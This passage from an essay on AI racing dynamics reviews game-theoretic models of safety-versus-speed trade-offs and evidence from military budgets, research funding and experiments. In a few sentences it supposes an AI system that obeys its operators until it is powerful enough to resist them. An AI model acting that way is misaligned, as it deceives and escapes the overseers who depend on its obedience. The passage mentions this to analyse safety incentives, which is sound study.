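The table's case with a π of 0.2, where the winner sets the risk, shows how this can happen. With two firms, each expects to gain about 0.015, after allowing for a 7.7% risk of catastrophe. With three, the risk rises to 10% and each firm's share of the prize shrinks, so each expects to lose 0.04. All three would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that quit would still face the 7.7% risk created by the other two, with no chance of winning. It would expect to lose 0.077, so it stays in the race.

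Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the same critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, but above it they make AGI more dangerous.

This is probably because firms value waiting differently on either side of the cutoff. If AGI is worth reaching, a firm that can move faster is more likely to succeed, so it has more reason to protect that success. If firms race only because others will get there anyway, extra resources for everyone bring rivals' dangerous systems closer and make waiting a worse option. Firms can then increase what they put into speed by more than the extra resources they gained, leaving less for safety than before.

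That possibility matters for the crowding-out claim because investment in safety could shrink in amount as well as share while budgets grow. If a government doubled every lab's computing power, we couldn't assume that some of the increase would go to safety. For the same reason, a limit on computing power could make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and less dangerous in one with many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't claim to know which side of the cutoff the real industry is on.

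Firms with many rivals can still show restraint if they can all watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh show that under perfect observation, there is a limit on how far a race between two firms can go, and that this limit extends to any number of firms. It does so because each firm that stops prompts another to stop, until the last one has no reason to continue alone.

The limit may still change with the number of rivals, because it depends on the percentage gain in profit from pulling ahead. In the leading example, where firms share a prize according to a contest success function, that gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N* for *N* equal firms. It is therefore a third larger with three firms than with two, and the firms would accept a correspondingly higher risk before stopping.

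## When rivalry leaves safety intact or raises it

A powerful weapon is worth little if it often misfires, and the same is true of a powerful AI system that ignores orders. Where safety helps a side win, premise 2 fails, and a threat can lead that side to spend more on safety rather than less.

Suppose a state divides a budget of 1 between a weapon's power and its reliability, and the weapon's military value is the product of the two. Putting 80% into power gives a value of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, while an even split gives 0.25. In a ratio-form contest with a decisiveness (*m*) of 1, the state with the even split beats the other 61% of the time. A state that had neglected reliability in peacetime would therefore spend more on it once a rival appeared. But a state that had put 70% of its budget into reliability would cut that share to 50%, because any more would lower its chance of winning.

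Economists call two goods complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that safety and research progress are complements in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a state that learns more can get the same performance at less risk.

### The performance cost of safety

In the logistic race between two states, each unit of safety lowered performance by one unit. Let it lower performance by *c* units instead, so that a state's performance is *y* = *x* − *cs*. Cutting safety by a small unit now raises state 1's chance of winning by *m* × *c* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ units. The value of winning and the added risk of disaster are the same as before, so at the best choice

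*m* × *c* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*s*₁ − (1 − η)*s*₂] = *p*₁

Equal states choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. The condition becomes η*mcs*/2 = 1, and each state chooses

*s* = min(1, 2/(η*mc*))

The table gives the results when enmity (η) is 1 and decisiveness is 8.

| Performance cost (*c*) | Safety level | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
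| 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |

Halving *c* helps safety as much as halving enmity or decisiveness. Crowding out now begins only when η*mc* exceeds 2, so a low *c* lets states keep complete safety in a much fiercer race. If safety doesn't reduce performance, or improves it, they keep complete safety however fierce the race is.

Until safety is complete, the states give up the same amount of performance whatever *c* is, so when each unit of safety requires less performance, the whole gain goes to safety. That depends on the requirement falling for every unit. Suppose instead that a breakthrough lets states achieve only the first 0.2 units without losing performance, while each further unit still requires giving up one unit of performance. The states then stay at 25% safety, because the last unit requires as much performance as before. Each gains 0.2 units of performance, so the odds don't change. If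 the breakthrough covers the first 0.4 units, safety rises to 40%, because a state that went any lower would gain no performance.

Trager, Bova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which risk compensation can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough. Total safety rises only once safety is so cheap that companies reach a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A small improvement is therefore most useful to careless companies, which are already at the boundary, while companies that are more careful may just respond by taking extra risks. A breakthrough can raise total risk in the model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely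 in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

### Which safety work is cheap

None of this work measures *c*, but it probably varies widely between kinds of safety work. Reliability and instruction-following should have a low *c*, because a commander can do more with a system that works and obeys. Security should too, because a developer can lose its lead if a rival steals its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale with five levels of security, the highest able to withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get them to level four or five. For security, then, a stronger rival directly raises the return to safety, contrary to premise 4.

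Military rivalry gives a state a competitive reason to prevent only the AI failures that would show up before it wins. If an AI system obeyed until it was powerful enough to resist, its obedience would help the state win, and the state would have no competitive reason to check whether it would later resist.

Delay and withheld deployment have a high *c* because they give up what the states are competing over. Some safety work that needs few resources is also hard to use because it depends on delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a model by Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's AI stays within the range of capability that the developer can handle. The developer uses evaluations to detect when a system is about to leave that range, and must then be able to stop. An evaluation may need only a few researchers and little computing power, but acting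 on a bad result means delay. A government under threat could keep its whole testing budget and still lose most of the benefit if it is unwilling to delay.

Speed also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the most capable systems, both to study and to do research. If so, slowing capability development also slows safety research, and some investment in capability counts as investment in safety.

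Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a related argument about developers who are in a hurry but reasonable. If each gain in usefulness matters less than the one before, capability research enlarges the "safety budget", because a developer with a very useful system loses less by giving up some of that usefulness for safety. This doesn't hold in the logistic race, where equal gains in capability leave both states' safety levels unchanged.

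### When danger makes slowing down worthwhile

Fear of disaster can also restrain rivals, even when safety is expensive. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was open to a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but Fudenberg and Koh report that he added, "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Hassabis and Amodei were describing a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

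*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when firms can solve that problem without a government. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The safety threshold moves at speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The effective hazard λ is the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to racing firms as the danger they face. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes.

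| Effective hazard (λ) | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below the first cutoff, this extra growth outweighs the danger, so both prefer to race. The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races whatever happens. Racing adds (1 − *g*)α to that firm's profit growth. Above this cutoff, even a brief pause on the safety threshold is worth giving up that growth.

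With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, these equal a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster within a year. They are so high because, with α at 2, each year of full-speed work multiplies a firm's profits by more than seven if its rival stands still. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.2, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, or about a 10% and an 18% chance of disaster within a year.

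Stronger rivalry can make pacing easier in this model. If α is 0.4 and *g* is one half, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the first cutoff from 0.15 to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.2. The firms take more of their gains from each other, so racing together brings them less while the danger stays the same. This result assumes that each firm sees the other speed up and responds immediately. As detection takes longer, the hazard needed to sustain pacing rises towards the second cutoff, which doesn't depend on β.

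Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up, then resume racing. If the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed down. That small loss is enough to keep both firms in a race that neither prefers. The leader also races forever if capabilities are already so far beyond the safety threshold that waiting for the threshold to catch up would take too long.

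These results may fit states less well than firms, because states also fear conquest, which is hard to represent as lost profit.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues model states using the logistic race with two changes. A state either pauses, with complete safety, or races at a safety level of 85%, and a disaster has a payoff of −*C* instead of 0. They call enmity (η) the "winner's advantage" and measure technological uncertainty as the inverse of decisiveness.

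Suppose that two equal states have η at 1 and *m* at 10. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of its victories end in disaster. When *C* is 1.6, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6), which is also 0.5, so it gains nothing by breaking the pause. If the rival is already racing, however, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time, so it will pause only if *C* is at least 8.9.

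The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to the three pairs of values they examine. The last column shows the result when equal states can choose any level of safety, as in the original race.

| Enmity and decisiveness | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing is best even against a racer from | Complete safety with free choice from |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, *m* = 10 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 | *C* = 4.0 |
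| η = 1, *m* = 5 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 | *C* = 1.5 |
| η = 0.7, *m* = 10 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 | *C* = 2.5 |

Between the first two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Above the second threshold, each state pauses regardless of what its rival does.

Roussel and colleagues restrict states to two options because they think governments actually choose between pausing and racing. If states could instead cut safety by small amounts, the first cut would gain the most speed per unit of risk, so preventing any cuts would take a greater fear of disaster than under the two-option restriction. With η at 1, *m* at 10 and *C* at 1.6, states free to choose any safety level would undercut each other until safety fell to 52%. A moratorium with a clear line between stopping and continuing could therefore hold in conditions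 where a general promise to be careful would not.

If the states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with η at 1 and *m* at 10. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government would rather accept defeat than run a 15% risk of disaster.

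### Why a shared danger may not deter anyone

David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's model compares being the first to deploy AGI with being second. Let *q* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* its value, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the harm that a disaster does to each state. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader expects *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. The follower gains nothing from a safe system but suffers equally from a disaster, so it expects −(1 − *q*)*D*. The shared harm cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *qV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

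With *q* at 0.9 and *I* at 1, a state would deploy first if the system were worth more than about 1.1. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the system is worth more than 6.7 when *D* is 50, or 56.7 when *D* is 500. Tan calls the range between the lower threshold and the higher one the "suicide region". A greater potential disaster widens this region but does not deter any state from deploying.

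The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. To relax this assumption, let *r* be the chance of avoiding a disaster if the state waits. A state then deploys first only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (*r* − *q*)*D*]/*q*. In the table, *q* remains 0.9 and *I* remains 1.

| What happens if the state waits | Chance of avoiding disaster (*r*) | Deploys if *V* exceeds, at *D* = 50 | At *D* = 500 |
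|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 100% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| The rival deploys a safer system | 95% | 3.9 | 28.9 |
| The rival deploys an equally safe system | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The rival deploys a less safe system | 88% | 0 | Any value |

The third row shows Tan's main model. The first row matches the nuclear standoff that Tan contrasts with it, where a state that waits survives and a greater potential disaster does deter a first strike. In the last row, fear of disaster makes a state hurry because it trusts its rival's precautions less than its own. A difference of only two percentage points is enough to justify deploying a system that has no value in itself. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and sees it in AI developers who justify racing by saying they are more committed to safety than their rivals.

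The models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues are closer to the first two rows, because one side's restraint can lower the risk. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, is also closer to those rows. In it, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan responds that their model covers the decision to start a race, whereas in a race already under way each side has to take its rival's acceleration as given.

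A pause might still reduce the risk. In simulations reported in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the risk of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed, 29% if one pauses for 12 months and 27% if both do. If both pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7% if the danger ends with the first country's AI takeoff, but only to 79% if the second country's takeoff still happens.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race. That follows if states learn from the accident only that *D* is larger than they thought. But if the accident also made the rival more cautious, *r* would rise and the larger *D* would begin to deter racing.

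### Is the prize worth racing for?

Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's interest even if one accepts much of this view. Dung also worked on the moratorium model, so the two arguments aren't entirely independent.

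One argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. It then lowers the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because racing increases several risks that technical safety research alone can't remove. For instance, a state that expects its rival to win might start a preventive war, and AI that could locate nuclear submarines would weaken deterrence. It also lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, on the grounds that the winner probably wouldn't get a decisive advantage.

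Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but with these payoffs a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If racing would certainly lead the rival to race too, restraint is better whenever the chance that the rival would reciprocate it is above one third. With the original payoffs, that chance would have to be above two thirds. These fractions are illustrations, since the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes.

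They also question whether a lead would be large enough, or last long enough, to win the prize. AI that would overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. The rival might also catch up by stealing the leading model or training its own on the leader's outputs. If it expected to be dominated, it might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The best reply is that AI could speed up AI research. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming before the rival could copy the technology or attack it, especially if progress came from better algorithms rather than more chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced American policymakers, expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage". On this view, a state that holds back is relying on its rival's restraint to stay independent.

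Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone to keep control of AI, and that a state that lost control would have no advantage to use. This is a strong objection to reckless speed, but it doesn't show that the advantage of being first would be small. A state that believed it could keep control would still want to be first, and could argue that a large lead would give it time to be careful.

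Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and talent still moved between countries. The American policies of 2026 make that claim harder to defend for the United States, but they are not evidence that China would race whatever the United States did.

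A threatened state has good reason to protect its models from theft, but better security would also raise the value of winning, because a lead that nobody can steal is more likely to be decisive. In the logistic race, a higher value of winning means greater enmity, which can crowd out the safety work that reduces performance more.

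## What national budgets give up when threats rise

Crowding out is easier to study in national budgets than in AI, because governments have recorded their military and civilian spending for generations. The guns-versus-butter model predicts that when a rival grows stronger, a state will buy more arms and have less left for everything else. Researchers can use budgets to check whether governments do arm more under threat and what they give up to pay for it. Research budgets are an even closer parallel to AI, because a military project that hires civilian scientists resembles a lab that moves its researchers from safety to capability.

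### Do threats raise military spending?

*The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) found that a rise of one percentage point in a country's probability of a fatal military dispute was associated with a 3% rise in its military spending. The study covered 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 and controlled for arms races, the spending of friendly countries, civil war, democracy, national output and any fighting that broke out. Because a government that arms may provoke the disputes that seem to justify its arms, the researchers used predicted risk as their measure of threat. They estimated the probability of a fatal dispute between each pair of countries, then combined these probabilities into one figure per country.

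At that rate, a country that spends 2% of its GDP on the military would spend about 2.3% if its risk of a fatal dispute rose from 2% to 7%. That increase is clear but modest for such a large rise in danger.

The main weakness is the predictors, which Nordhaus and colleagues took from theories that link peace to democracy and trade, and war to the balance of power. Some of these predictors could affect military budgets directly. For example, a country that trades heavily with its neighbours may face less risk of war, but it may also have more business leaders who want the money spent on ports instead.

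More recent research suggests that wealth matters as well as danger. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) describes International Monetary Fund research on large military buildups in 164 countries since the Second World War. The research counts a buildup as a boom if average military spending over two years rises by at least one percentage point of GDP. About half of the 215 booms came just after fighting on the country's own territory or led to it within three years. In the other half, governments armed without a war at home, and not necessarily because of a threat. Military spending tends to rise after economic growth and increases in government revenue, so some governments may buy weapons because they can afford them.

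If arms deter attack, countries that spent more would face less danger, so Nordhaus and colleagues' estimate could be too low. This bias is probably small. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found that higher military spending reduces conflict only slightly in the long run and not at all in the short run.

The latest figures fit the theory, although many things changed at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* reports that military spending rose 14% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia in 2025. It attributes the renewed focus on defence to wars in Europe and the Middle East, wider tensions and doubts about old alliances.

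Some governments limit military spending even when threatened. Trebesch and Marzian, economists who study how countries pay for rearmament, cite Britain in the 1930s, which kept to balanced budgets and appeasement and was ill prepared when Germany attacked. They chose the example to support their argument that Germany should exempt defence from its borrowing limits, but it does show that a strict budget limit can protect civilian spending from military spending, as well as the other way round.

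### What governments cut

The evidence is weaker for the next step in the argument, that money for arms comes out of other programmes. In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) assembled the central government budgets of 20 countries from 1870 to 2022 and identified 114 military booms. They found little sign that governments cut social spending to rearm. Governments paid for wars mainly with debt, and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes.

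Balima and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their larger sample. The average boom adds 2.7 percentage points of GDP to military spending, and social spending doesn't fall on average. Within three years of the boom's start, the budget deficit has widened by about 2.6 points of GDP and public debt has grown by about 7 points, compared with countries that aren't rearming.

In a sizeable minority of military spending booms (26%), however, governments relied mainly on cuts elsewhere. In these booms, non-military spending, excluding debt interest, fell by more than 20% in real terms within three years. About half of the cuts came from social programmes, and governments cut both health and education. Some fall in other spending was inevitable in this group because the researchers sorted the booms by how governments paid for them, but the sorting did not determine how deep the cuts went or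 where they fell. In booms that came with war at home, social spending fell in real terms however governments paid for the military.

Governments also tend to borrow first and cut other programmes in later years, when loans become more expensive or harder to get. A study that followed budgets for only a year or two would miss most of these cuts.

When military spending enlarges the budget, social programmes receive a smaller share of it even if they keep all their money. The crisis behind the buildup may also create new needs, such as care for refugees and wounded soldiers. Social spending might then have grown faster without the buildup, but comparing budgets before and after would not reveal this shortfall.

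Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *How governments finance and defund military spending*, estimated the full mix of borrowing, taxes and cuts that 167 countries used to fund military spending. An earlier version, *Funding and Defunding Military Spending*, gives the period as 1817 to 2024. The table shows how governments covered each extra unit of military spending, measured as a share of GDP. The borrowing figure for high-debt countries is the remainder after subtracting taxes and cuts.

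| Countries | Borrowing | Higher taxes | Cuts to civilian spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Low debt | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| High debt | 41% | 33% | 26% |

On average, civilian programmes lose 18 cents for each extra dollar of military spending. They would lose the whole dollar if the total budget were fixed. Larger buildups come with deeper cuts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Marzian and Trebesch, who looked at social spending in 20 countries, while Bolouri and colleagues counted all civilian spending in many more. The figures are associations, and governments with high debts may have been about to cut civilian programmes anyway.

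Bolouri and colleagues also found that civilian programmes gain more from disarmament than they lose from rearmament. The civilian share rises by five percentage points when the military share falls by ten, but drops by less than two when the military share rises by ten. If these estimates reflect cause and effect, a rivalry harms civilian programmes more by preventing disarmament than by causing rearmament. Budgets do not show the harm from prevented disarmament, because it consists of civilian increases that never happened.

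In *Guns, Butter, and Growth*, Carter, Ondercin and Palmer examined how American military and social budgets moved together with growth, taxes, public debt and the amount of money in circulation between 1947 and 2007. They used vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all of them. Whether a trade-off appeared depended on the relative importance leaders gave to protecting the welfare state, to borrowing and to other aims. The method relies on timing, so it can mislead when a government announces a buildup long before paying for it and other budgets adjust in the meantime.

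Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, found that American military spending and transfers, such as pensions and benefits, rose together in economic downturns, usually funded by borrowing. In good times, military cuts came before lasting increases in transfers. They read this as evidence against a strict trade-off. But unemployment raises benefit payments automatically, so both budgets could rise in a recession even if they competed for the money a government was free to allocate.

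### The British aid cut

In February 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Britain would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for raising military spending to 2.5% of GDP in 2027. Britain was spending about 2.3% of GDP on defence at the time, so the two sums were roughly equal. The change took 40% of the aid budget and increased the defence budget by about 9%.

This was unusual compared with the average that Bolouri and colleagues found. At 18 cents in the dollar, an extra 0.2% of GDP for defence would have taken 0.036% of GDP from civilian programmes. Spread evenly over civilian spending of, say, 40% of GDP, that would have cut each programme by about a tenth of one percent.

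Britain was likely to concentrate its cuts on aid. The government had promised not to raise the main taxes and had set limits on its own borrowing, which left little except spending cuts, and aid benefits people abroad, who don't vote in British elections. Anneliese Dodds resigned as development minister over the decision, and wrote that she had expected ministers to discuss taxes and the borrowing rules as well.

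The government said it was cutting aid to pay for defence, so the link between the two budgets doesn't have to be inferred from statistics. But aid might have been cut anyway. An earlier government had already reduced it from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021, citing the pandemic's strain on public finances. The threat from Russia may have had more influence on where the money went than on whether aid was cut.

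### Why the whole budget can grow

The guns-versus-butter model gives each state a fixed quantity of resources, which represents the whole economy and not just the government's budget. A government that needs more money can tax households and firms, or borrow and leave later taxpayers to repay. The model therefore allows social programmes to survive a military boom, because private consumption or future consumption can shrink instead.

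Much of this expansion lasts. According to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), which presents Marzian and Trebesch's findings, average tax revenues were still 20 to 30% above their original level more than a decade after a buildup began, and top tax rates were around 15 percentage points higher. Debt gradually fell, but governments rarely repealed the new taxes completely. Neutral countries, such as Sweden and Switzerland during the world wars, followed the same pattern. A civilian programme that survives the buildup may later have more tax revenue to draw on.

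The economy can also grow to meet part of the demand. Balima and colleagues report that an extra dollar of military spending typically raises output by almost a dollar. Three years after the start of a peacetime boom in military spending, private consumption was about 3% higher than it would have been without one. The guns-versus-butter model omits this growth because it assumes fixed resources. Ilzetzki's *Guns and Growth* (2025) finds broad agreement across a large literature that economies expand to accommodate military buildups. The Kiel Institute, which published the review, concludes that the extra money, labour and raw materials for the military have not come entirely at the expense of private consumption.

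These estimates are imprecise. Governments arm when revenues are growing, which makes military spending look better for the economy than it is, and when war is near, which makes it look worse. To limit both problems, the IMF researchers excluded wars, fragile states and some commodity exporters. They also looked at spending booms triggered by events abroad or alliance decisions. Their estimate stayed close to a dollar of added output for each dollar spent.

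Military spending funded by debt can crowd out private investment instead of other government spending. The same research examined 4.6 million companies in 41 countries from 1995 to 2023. When public debt rose during a military boom, companies' investment depended more on their cash on hand, which suggests they found it harder to borrow. When debt didn't rise, investment depended less on cash. Military orders helped most in defence industries and did little in countries that bought most of their weapons abroad.

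Some governments have changed their rules to allow larger budgets. According to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), Germany rewrote the borrowing limits in its constitution, and the European Union activated escape clauses for defence and created a common borrowing programme. The ESM estimates that raising euro area military spending towards 3.5% of GDP would require about €45 billion in extra annual spending until 2035.

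Higher taxes also need political support. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (Galindo-Silva, 2020) models a government that can lose power to a foreign invader, in a civil war or at an election. The government must decide whether to invest in its capacity to raise taxes, which benefits it only if it stays in power. A foreign threat encourages that investment if it leads the opposition to support the government, and if this support outweighs the added danger of invasion. Political institutions must also be weak enough for the government itself to benefit from the revenue. If the opposition takes advantage of the threat instead, the government has less reason to build a tax system that its successors will use.

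Galindo-Silva illustrates both outcomes with Mexico. When Spain tried to reconquer the country in 1829, the political factions paused their quarrels and Congress gave the president extraordinary powers. He used them to introduce the first national income tax, which lasted two years. During the war with the United States from 1846 to 1848, rival Mexican units fought each other in the capital, and the government raised money by mortgaging and selling Church property. Two episodes can't establish a general rule, but they show that an external threat doesn't guarantee a larger budget.

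Borrowing helps less in AI, because a government can't borrow chips that haven't been made or researchers who are five years from finishing their training. The director in the opening example could receive a much larger grant and still have only 100 qualified people to assign. The contest models' assumption of a fixed budget therefore fits chips and researchers better than it fits public finance.

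### Defence research and civilian research

When the American government spends more on research, much of the money raises researchers' pay instead of buying more research, as Austan Goolsbee pointed out in a 1998 paper on the pay of scientists and engineers. This happens because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of trained researchers changes slowly. Goolsbee found the effect to be especially large in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30 to 50% too high. Private employers without government contracts also have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research. However, some of the rise in pay may have come from growing demand for physicists and engineers elsewhere, such as in civil aviation.

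In work published in 2025, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen reached the more favourable conclusion that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. They compared industries across rich countries, and individual firms in France. Because a government may fund industries that are already doing well, they measured the effect using changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on world politics than on an industry's prospects. Research employment also rose, so the extra private money did not just go to higher salaries.

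This method also can't fully separate the effect of research funding from the effect of weapons purchases. Governments that fund more military research usually order more weapons too, and a firm might do more research to win those orders.

Both findings can be true, because public money can raise pay and still attract private investment, especially if new researchers enter the field quickly. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers who each earn $1 million a year, and that a government adds $20 million for a military project. If nobody new can join, pay rises to $1.2 million, and a safety institute with a budget of $12 million can employ 10 researchers instead of 12. A study of public spending would not record this as crowding out, because the institute's budget has not changed.

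If the higher pay instead drew 20 people into the field, pay would fall back to $1 million and the institute could keep all 12. The actual outcome is probably between the two cases, and closer to the second as time passes.

For AI in the near term, Goolsbee's result seems the better guide. Advanced chips and leading specialists are scarce, and several wealthy companies already compete for them. Military demand makes these shortages worse because it falls on a few industries, including aerospace and electronics, and workers and equipment can't easily move between sectors. Over five or ten years, Moretti and colleagues' result becomes more relevant, as universities train more people and manufacturers build more factories. Shortages can also encourage efficiency. Ilzetzki's earlier work suggests that firms with more orders than they could fill learned to produce more with what they had.

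Even if military funding stimulates private AI research, safety may not benefit. Moretti and colleagues measured private research as a whole. A lab that won a Pentagon contract might put all of its own extra spending into capability, which would raise private investment but reduce safety's share of it.

The same tension between discovery and displacement affects economic growth. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, models an economy where military spending reduces civilian investment but also, at moderate levels, produces useful technology. At higher levels, secrecy and the diversion of scientists from civilian research lower productivity. If *b* is the share of GDP that goes to the military, the growth rate is

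growth = −0.05 + 0.06(1 − *b*)(1 + 5*b* − 60*b*²)

The first number is the loss from machines and buildings wearing out. The term 1 − *b* is what remains for civilian use, and the last bracket is the effect of the military on productivity. With no military, the economy grows by 1% a year. Growth peaks at about 1.4% when the military takes 3.2% of GDP, and drops below 1% once the military's share passes about 6.5%. Chakraborty chose the numbers to produce this rise and fall instead of estimating them, so the peak is not a guide to how much any country should spend. The model shows how defence research can help civilian technology at first and displace it later.

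### How a small programme can lose

The budget data in these studies has no separate category for AI safety. Spending on it is so small beside health or pensions that a government could abolish its safety programmes without changing the estimates. The finding that rearmament usually leaves social spending intact therefore offers little reassurance about AI safety. That finding comes from programmes with millions of beneficiaries, many of whom vote and would notice a cut within weeks. Safety research has few organised defenders, and the people it protects may never know that it protected them.

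In that respect, AI safety looks more like British aid. When a government needs money quickly, a small programme without strong political support can lose a large part of its budget while the rest of the civilian budget hardly changes. A safety programme could also grow with everything else during the first years of a buildup, when governments borrow freely, and then lose its funding once debt becomes a concern.

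The comparison with aid has limits. Most of the benefits of aid go to people in other countries, whereas an AI disaster could harm the state that neglected safety. A government that understood this would have more reason to protect safety funding. Safety programmes are also cheap, so cutting them would free up very little money. Britain saved 0.2% of its national income by cutting aid, and no government could save close to that by cutting AI safety. Safety programmes are more likely to come under pressure to give up staff and computing power, which a military project may need even when it doesn't need the money.

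Some safety work could gain from rearmament if officials classify it as defence. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to related purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks and supporting innovation. Securing AI models against theft easily fits that description. Research into whether an advanced system would resist its operators is harder to present as a contribution to national strength, and slower deployment has no budget line that could be protected this way.

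## Experiments and weapons programmes as tests of the trade-off

Budget records don't show what a government would have done if the threat had been smaller. Laboratory experiments are better suited to that question because the experimenter controls the contest. Researchers can't control weapons programmes in this way, but the people who ran them faced real rivals and dangers.

### Guns and butter in the laboratory

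*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people that tested Hirshleifer's guns-versus-butter model. Pairs of participants divided their resources between producing a joint income and competing for shares of it. Their choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, but drifted slightly towards cooperation, especially when the same pairs played together throughout.

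Participants produced less when the experimenters made competing for shares more effective, according to the summary of the study in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003). Under some settings, the poorer participants narrowed the gap with the richer ones, an effect known as the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) adds that the richer side pulled further ahead only when decisiveness was high enough.

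Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, found more fighting than the theory predicts. Each of their 76 participants divided an endowment between income and conflict. If neither player in a pair spent anything on conflict, both kept everything. Otherwise, a lottery weighted by their spending picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's income to take. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, self-interested, risk-neutral players spend half their endowment on conflict.

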